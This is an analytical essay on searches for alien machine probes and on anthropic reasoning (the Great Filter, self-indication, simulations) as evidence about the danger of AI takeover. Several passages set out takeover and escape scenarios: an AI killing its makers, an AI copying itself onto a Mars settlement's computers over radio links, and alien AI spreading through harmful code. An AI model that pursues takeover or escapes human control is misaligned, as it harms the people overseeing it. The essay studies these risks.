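Astronomers have surveyed parts of both regions for natural asteroids. *Search for L4 Earth Trojan asteroids* (2026) reports that the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, while travelling to an asteroid elsewhere, photographed nine fields around the point ahead of Earth and found no asteroids. About 73 asteroids a few hundred metres across could still be there. A 10-metre probe that reflected light as well as an asteroid would be hundreds of times fainter than those. The two asteroids known to share this region arrived by chance and will probably leave within tens of thousands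 of years.

Benford (2019), in *Looking for Lurkers*, recommends searching the "co-orbitals", small bodies that take a year to circle the Sun and regularly pass close to Earth. An alien probe on one of them would have raw materials, a firm anchor and somewhere to hide. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), nobody had yet examined the co-orbitals with planetary radar.

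Some astronomers think they may have found artificial objects even closer. Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues studied photographs taken at the Palomar Observatory in California in the 1950s, mostly before the first artificial satellite. One plate from April 1950 contains nine points of light that do not appear in pictures taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Villarroel's group later reported that such points were rarer in the Earth's shadow, as would be expected if they were sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. Vidal and colleagues report that other researchers attribute some of the points to flaws in the photographic plates, and that a 2026 analysis by Watters and colleagues disputes the shadow result. The old plates alone are poor evidence for alien machines, since nobody can observe the same points again.

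### Visitors from other stars

Astronomers have found three objects passing through the solar system from interstellar space. In 2018, Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested that the first, 'Oumuamua, might be a spacecraft with a light sail. Other astronomers proposed natural explanations, and 'Oumuamua left before anyone could collect enough data to settle the question.

Astronomers were better prepared for the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, which they discovered in July 2025. It looks and behaves mostly like an ordinary comet. In *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025) listened for radio signals from it the day before its closest approach to Earth. Nine signals passed their first tests, but they traced all of them to interference. They ruled out a steady transmitter above 0.1 watts, about a tenth of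 the power of a mobile phone, at most frequencies from 1 to 12 gigahertz.

Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) used the Allen Telescope Array in California and also found no credible signal (*A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*). Li, Tao and Zhang (2026) listened with FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, on four dates between October 2025 and January 2026 (*Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*). They lowered the limit to about 0.003 watts over a narrower range of frequencies. Both searches were far more sensitive than those of nearby stars, where the limit is 10¹³ watts, but they covered one object during a few observations and could not have detected a probe that was switched off.

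### What the null results exclude

| Kind of machine life | What the searches rule out or limit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-wide energy use | Griffith and colleagues found no use above 85% of the starlight in 100,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues found no swarms in 129 galaxies, with a typical limit of 0.3% in quiet ones. | Machines at every star that use very little of its light |
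| Star-scale energy use | Suazo and colleagues found seven possible partial Dyson spheres among five million stars. Follow-up has confirmed none and explained most of them. | Smaller swarms, and most of the Milky Way's stars |
| Active transmitters | Breakthrough Listen found no narrow signals above about 10¹³ watts from 1,327 stars. Croft limited very powerful wideband transmitters at 210,191 stars. | Weak or occasional signals, and beams that miss the Earth |
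| Small dormant probes | People would probably have noticed one in plain view on the Earth's surface. | Nearly everywhere else in the solar system |

The small, quiet probes that Ivliev predicts could escape all of these searches. The easiest way to start looking for them is to search all of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's pictures by computer, since they already have the necessary resolution. For the co-orbitals, astronomers could use the radar on NASA's Deep Space Network antennas and check asteroids for the unusual way metal surfaces reflect light.

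The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should find many more interstellar objects, so astronomers could look for any with a strange shape, colour or path. But a dark 10-metre probe in the asteroid belt would be at least 100 times too faint to show up in one of Rubin's ordinary images. We would probably have to send spacecraft close to the asteroids to find it.

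## What the silence implies about the danger from AI

Astronomers have found no machine life, and nobody seems to have taken over the solar system before us. These observations put an upper limit on how often civilisations arise and then send out machines that spread. They don't show whether civilisations are rare or usually fail to spread, and AI could help explain only the failure to spread.

Let N be the number of stars in the galaxy, e the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and s the chance that such a civilisation sends out machines that spread. If the civilisations' fates are independent, the chance of silence is

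P(silence) = exp(−N × e × s)

The chance that a galaxy is silent depends only on the average number of civilisations it produces multiplied by s, the chance that each one spreads. A galaxy with a million civilisations, each with one chance in a million of spreading, has a 37 per cent chance of being silent. So does a galaxy that produces one civilisation on average, if every civilisation spreads. Naudé uses an equivalent product and infers from the lack of visible civilisations that intelligent life must rarely arise. This doesn't follow from the product alone, because a very low s would explain the silence equally well.

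Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, e is either one in a billion or one in 10 trillion, and s is either one half or one in a thousand. We start by treating all four combinations of e and s as equally likely.

| Chance of a civilisation per star (e) | Chance that it spreads (s) | Expected expansions | Chance of silence | Probability given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | practically 0 |
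| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 31% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 2 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 99.999% | 34% |

The silence rules out only the combination of common civilisations and frequent spreading. It modestly lowers the probability that s is one half, from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. The probability that civilisations are common falls slightly further, to 31 per cent.

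Better knowledge of biology would make the silence much more informative about our future. If we learned that e is one in a billion, we could be almost certain that s is one in a thousand. If we learned that e is one in 10 trillion, the probability that s is one half would return to almost exactly 50 per cent, because we would expect silence whichever value s had.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion did a similar calculation with four explanations. The starting probabilities were 20 per cent for civilisations that are common and visible, 5 per cent for common but hidden, 5 per cent for common but self-destructive, and 70 per cent for rare. An empty sky rules out the first explanation, which raises the probability of widespread self-destruction to only 6.25 per cent and the probability that civilisations are rare to 87.5 per cent.

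### What a low chance of spreading would mean

Even if we knew that s was low, we wouldn't know why. Civilisations might die in wars, build AI that kills them and then stops, choose to stay at home, or find that self-replicating machines don't work. But a takeover by an AI that spreads raises s, which is why Lewis argued that such an AI cannot be the filter.

The silence can therefore raise or lower the danger from AI, depending on what we think usually stops civilisations. Suppose that when s is one half, 30 per cent of civilisations spread under their makers' control, 20 per cent lose control to an AI that spreads, and the rest fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The danger of a takeover is then 20 per cent. For the case where s is one in a thousand, compare two accounts of what goes wrong:

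- **AI kills its makers and stops.** If this happens to 90 per cent of civilisations, the silence raises our overall estimate of the danger from 55 to 66 per cent.
- **Permanent governments forbid expansion.** If they also keep AI under control, so that only 5 per cent of civilisations suffer a takeover, the silence lowers our estimate from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

Both calculations use the same astronomical evidence. To choose between the two accounts, we would have to study AI systems and governments.

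### Counting the people we could have been

The self-indication assumption, which weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation that it implies, can make the silence far more alarming. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one person is created if it lands tails, or two if it lands heads. If all you know is that you are one of the people created, the assumption makes heads twice as likely as tails.

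Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Somebody exists whichever way the coin lands, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Bostrom reasoned in much the same way when he argued that our existence is no evidence that life arises easily.

Katja Grace applied the self-indication assumption to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday* (2010). She imagined three worlds, each with three planets, and assumed that in every world only one planet gets as far as settling the galaxy. The worlds differ in where the other two planets fail:

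- If they fail before life begins, one planet reaches our stage.
- If they fail between the start of life and the start of civilisation, one planet reaches our stage.
- If they fail after becoming civilisations like ours, all three reach our stage.

If the worlds were equally likely at first, counting the planets at our stage changes the odds to 1:1:3, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the filter is late. With a million planets in each world, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000, and a late filter would be almost certain.

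The same thing happens in our example. If e is one in a billion, the galaxy produces 100 civilisations like ours on average. If e is one in 10 trillion, it produces 0.01. The self-indication assumption therefore favours the higher e by 10,000 to 1. The silence then rules out frequent spreading in a galaxy with so many civilisations, and the probability that s is one half falls to about 0.01 per cent. Most of this fall comes from the self-indication assumption. Without it, the silence lowered the probability only to 34 per cent.

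The LessWrong participant's version shows that this need not mean doom. The rule eliminates the possibility that civilisations are rare and leaves two equally likely possibilities, that other civilisations have hidden or that they have destroyed themselves.

*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection, which its author later withdrew. The objection was that we know so much about the Earth's history, size and chemistry that no other planet in the observable universe could match it. Any hypothesis that includes us therefore seems to contain exactly one such planet, however many aliens live elsewhere, so counting such planets could not favour one hypothesis over another. This reasoning mistakenly assumed from the start that we exist. Suppose there are four planets, including the Earth. If an early filter leaves life on only one of them, the chance that it is the Earth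 is one in four. If the filter is late and all four have life, the Earth is certain to have it. Our existence therefore favours the late filter by 4 to 1.

This explanation works only if the universe is fairly small. In a large enough universe, exact copies of the Earth would exist somewhere even if life were extremely rare, so somebody would have our experiences under either hypothesis. Grace's conclusion then depends on the disputed claim that a hypothesis is more likely if it implies more such people.

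Hanson already accepted that. He had used the self-indication assumption to reject an older "doomsday argument", which says roughly that most members of a fast-growing population live shortly before its end, so we should expect our own end to be near. In *Very Bad News*, he conceded that Grace had turned the same assumption into a new argument for doom. He drastically raised his estimate of the danger to humanity and became much keener on building better refuges.

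Refuges might well help people survive a war or an epidemic, but they would be of little use against an AI trying to take over the whole planet.

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared three rules: the self-sampling assumption, the self-indication assumption and "full non-indexical conditioning", which is based on how likely it is that anyone would have exactly our experiences. The last two usually agree, and both imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction. The self-sampling assumption sometimes gives a different answer. Grace accepted that at most one of the rules is correct, but concluded that if we are confident that one of them is, we should think extinction more likely than we did.

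Under the self-sampling assumption, the result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, in a universe with many galaxies like ours, the probability that s is one half stays at 34 per cent. If the class also includes the inhabitants of settled galaxies, and each such galaxy has a million times as many inhabitants as a civilisation like ours, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, because frequent spreading would make people at our early stage very unusual.

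### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, applied the self-indication assumption to civilisations that expand from galaxy to galaxy. They wrote q for the chance that a civilisation at our stage eventually does this, so q plays the same part as s. They treated the rate at which civilisations arise as so uncertain that every power of ten over a very wide range was equally likely. If P(q) describes someone's beliefs about q beforehand, their new beliefs should be proportional to

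P(q) / q

Halving q allows about twice as many civilisations to appear before expanders fill the available space. It therefore doubles the number of observers in our position.

Applying this formula to our two values of s lowers the probability from one half to 0.2 per cent. When we allow only two values of e, it falls further, to 0.01 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how much weight someone gave to very small probabilities beforehand. Someone who thought every value of q between 1 and 100 per cent equally likely would lower their average estimate from about 50 to 21 per cent. If they instead thought each tenfold range between one in 10,000 and one equally likely, their average would fall from 11 to 0.09 per cent.

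*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's original model ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are, and the strength of any argument about the filter depends on how long civilisations have had to spread. The objection is fair, but including time doesn't remove the pessimistic conclusion. Olson and Ord's model includes our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and the date cancels out of their formula.

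Olson and Ord also considered whether particular dangers become more likely. They split q into independent chances of getting past each challenge that all civilisations face:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose q is the product of q₁, the chance that a civilisation survives until intergalactic travel is possible, and q₂, the chance that it then expands. The update divides the probability of each value of q₁ by that value, and does the same for q₂, just as it does for q. We should therefore become more pessimistic about both survival and expansion, so we can't assume that civilisations fail to expand only because they happily choose to stay at home.

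This raises the estimated risk of an AI takeover that leaves nothing spreading through space. In Olson and Ord's model, a takeover by an AI that spreads would count as a success, so it becomes less likely, as Grace argued in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. The calculation doesn't show how much of the increased risk comes from AI, war or disease.

Searching the sky can't reverse the update to q. If astronomers found no expanding civilisations, we could suppose that civilisations arise less often, and our estimate of q would stay the same. Only starting an expansion ourselves would restore our original estimate, and Olson and Ord point out that this evidence would come too late to guide us through the danger.

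They did suggest a way to test the reasoning. If expanders travel at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, the self-indication assumption changes our beliefs about it to

P(v) / v³

Slow expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who initially thinks the highest practical speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light would, after applying the formula, be 99.9 per cent confident in the lower speed. Olson and Ord therefore expected Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to the stars at 20 per cent of the speed of light, to run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, that would also discredit Olson and Ord's pessimism about human survival.

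This test is weaker than it looks, because a search that finds no expanders changes our estimate of their speed. If a perfect search found none, the probability of the lower speed would return to its original 50 per cent. Olson and Ord left open what share of expanders existing surveys would have noticed. If the share is half, their formula puts the probability of the lower speed at only 63 per cent, and building a fast spacecraft would be mild evidence against the self-indication assumption.

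### Whether we are simulated

The self-indication assumption has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If two physical theories fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the assumption makes that theory a trillion times as likely before anyone does an experiment to compare them. It also makes us certain that we live in a world with infinitely many observers like us if we give such a world any chance at all. This more extreme case comes up in a discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. A LessWrong reader replied that the problem is the careless use of infinity.

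Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Shulman, made a more damaging reply to Grace. He argued that the self-indication assumption, followed consistently, favours the idea that we are living in a computer simulation and does not favour a late filter.

This builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage become able to simulate large numbers of people like us, almost none of those that could do so choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. A civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could simulate far more people than ever lived on planets. The self-indication assumption therefore strongly favours worlds in which civilisations expand and run simulations. If those worlds contained a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation as Grace's scenario does, the assumption would favour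 them by a trillion to one.

If every settled galaxy in our example runs a million simulated civilisations whose people see a sky like ours, the probability that s is one half rises from 0.01 per cent to about 91 per cent. The silence no longer rules out that civilisations are common and often spread, because an empty sky could be part of the simulation.

One commenter replied that this doesn't help anyone who assumes they are not simulated. For them, simulated people are irrelevant and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, our prospects of spreading are still poor, because simulating a galaxy-wide civilisation would take far more computing than simulating one on a single planet, and whoever runs the simulation would probably stop it first. Another commenter thought our choices matter much more if we are not simulated, so we should give that possibility extra weight in our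 decisions.

Xu and Shulman work out the consequences of the self-indication assumption without endorsing it. Their reply shows that the argument for doom is fragile, because the assumption can make it almost impossible or very likely that civilisations often spread through space, depending on whether distant civilisations run simulations. We know nothing about whether they do, so the assumption is a poor basis for estimating the danger from AI.

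### Why we are not machines

Under the self-sampling assumption, our being biological is evidence against a future full of machines, as in the earlier comparison of one biological observer with 99 machines. The self-indication assumption cancels this effect. Grace points out that the self-sampling assumption leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether the reference class includes AIs.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that in one future an AI replaces us after another 100 billion births, and 200 trillion machine minds follow. In another, people keep control and 200 trillion humans are eventually born.

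If the reference class includes only humans, it has 200 billion members in the future with the takeover and about 200 trillion in the future without it. Being among the first 100 billion is then about 1,000 times as likely in the future with the takeover, so the rule strongly favours that future. If the class also includes machines, it has about 200 trillion members in both futures, and the rule favours neither over the other. It instead favours a third future, in which people and machines both die out soon.

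No experiment can tell us which class to use, so this is weak evidence about AI in either direction. A simpler reason we might find ourselves biological is that every civilisation that creates machine minds must first pass through a period like ours, in which everyone is biological however many machines follow. Being biological is surprising only if we think of ourselves as chosen at random from the whole of history.

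We may also be wrong to assume we are biological. If we are simulated, our minds already run on a machine, and we would still believe we had ordinary bodies and brains.

### What we should do about it

Garrett thinks the silence makes it urgent to regulate AI strictly at the international level and to settle other planets. He doubts that regulation will work, partly because researchers all over the world are developing AI and governments would struggle to check who was obeying the rules.

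The case for regulating AI depends on whether AI systems are likely to escape control, whether or not the galaxy contains other civilisations. Garrett's estimate that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years isn't independent evidence that regulation is urgent, because he reached it by assuming that AI usually destroys them.

Garrett argues that if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from its mistakes. He also suggests using distant settlements to test advanced AI without endangering everyone. If two settlements each had an independent 50 per cent chance of destruction, both would be lost only one time in four. But settlements would probably use similar AI systems and exchange software, so their risks would not be independent.

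Distance would protect people best against a disaster that stayed where it began. A self-sufficient town on Mars could survive a nuclear war on Earth, and strict quarantine might keep out an engineered virus. The town would be much less safe from an AI that tried to follow people there. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so the AI could attack the town's computers, or copy itself onto them, long before any spacecraft arrived. Naudé suggests that a hostile alien AI might destroy a young civilisation this way, by broadcasting harmful code that the civilisation downloads.

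The same problem affects Garrett's proposed test sites. Researchers on Mars would want to send their results to Earth, and a dangerous AI could use the same connection. Cutting it would make the site safer but much less useful.

Even settling other stars might not protect people from an AI. Suppose colonists leave for a star 5 light years away at 1 per cent of the speed of light. A century later, an AI takes control of the Earth and sends probes after them at 10 per cent. The probes reach the star 150 years after the colonists set out, and 350 years before the colonists do. Settlement is therefore a reasonable precaution against war and disease, but a poor defence against the kind of AI most likely to spread.

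Naudé draws almost the opposite conclusion about regulation. His fear of hostile aliens comes partly from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which every civilisation hides, and destroys any other it finds. Naudé supports this with a simple game in which aliens gain something by striking the Earth and nothing by replying or keeping quiet. Striking is the best choice only because of the rewards he assigns. He notes that an attack might reveal the attackers to others, but the game includes no penalty for that.

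He argues that faster development of AI would give us at least a small chance of surviving such attackers. But he cites a wait of about 500 million years, which makes the chance of an arrival in any particular decade about one in 50 million. If building AI ten years sooner raised the risk of losing control of it by one percentage point, the added danger would be about 500,000 times the danger avoided. His call for more research into the Fermi paradox is much easier to defend. Learning how often life begins would help us separate e from s, and it needn't make AI more dangerous.

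*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* argues that, in a very large universe, many copies of our civilisation might face the same choices as we do. If civilisations were common, there would be more copies, so our choices would have greater total consequences. The paper concludes that someone who cares about the total should act as if civilisations are about as common as the silence allows.

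An example shows how large this effect could be. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilisation, there would be a trillion civilisations, and we would almost certainly have noticed. If one star in 10²⁰ did, there would be only about 100, which is compatible with our seeing none of them. A rate of one in 10²⁰ would also produce 10 billion times as many copies of us as a rate of one in 10³⁰.

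On this reasoning, other civilisations would already have settled about 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time our descendants arrived, and only about 1.5 per cent would stay empty if we never left home. Someone who expected those civilisations to use the space well would have less reason to prevent human extinction for the sake of the distant future, and more reason to improve what our descendants do with it. This applies only to extinction from causes other than AI, because an AI that killed us might settle the same space for its own purposes. The argument also leaves out the interests of people alive today, who would have good reason to object to extinction even if other civilisations used the space well.

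A more general objection applies to any plan for escaping a late filter, including racing to launch self-replicating robots. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) opens with a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Shulman argues that earlier civilisations probably tried the same plans we would. Even knowing about the Great Filter gives us no advantage, since they could have worked that out too.

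At Garrett's rate, about 50 million civilisations have reached our stage. If only one in a thousand had tried a particular plan for reaching the stars, 50,000 would have tried it. If the plan worked more than 0.006 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them failed would be below 5 per cent.

But this objection holds only if civilisations are common. If we are the first in our part of the universe, nobody nearby has tried any of these plans, and the silence is no evidence about whether they work. The objection also applies only to plans that would lead to visible expansion. Strict control of AI might have kept a million civilisations safe on their own planets, and we would still see no sign of them.
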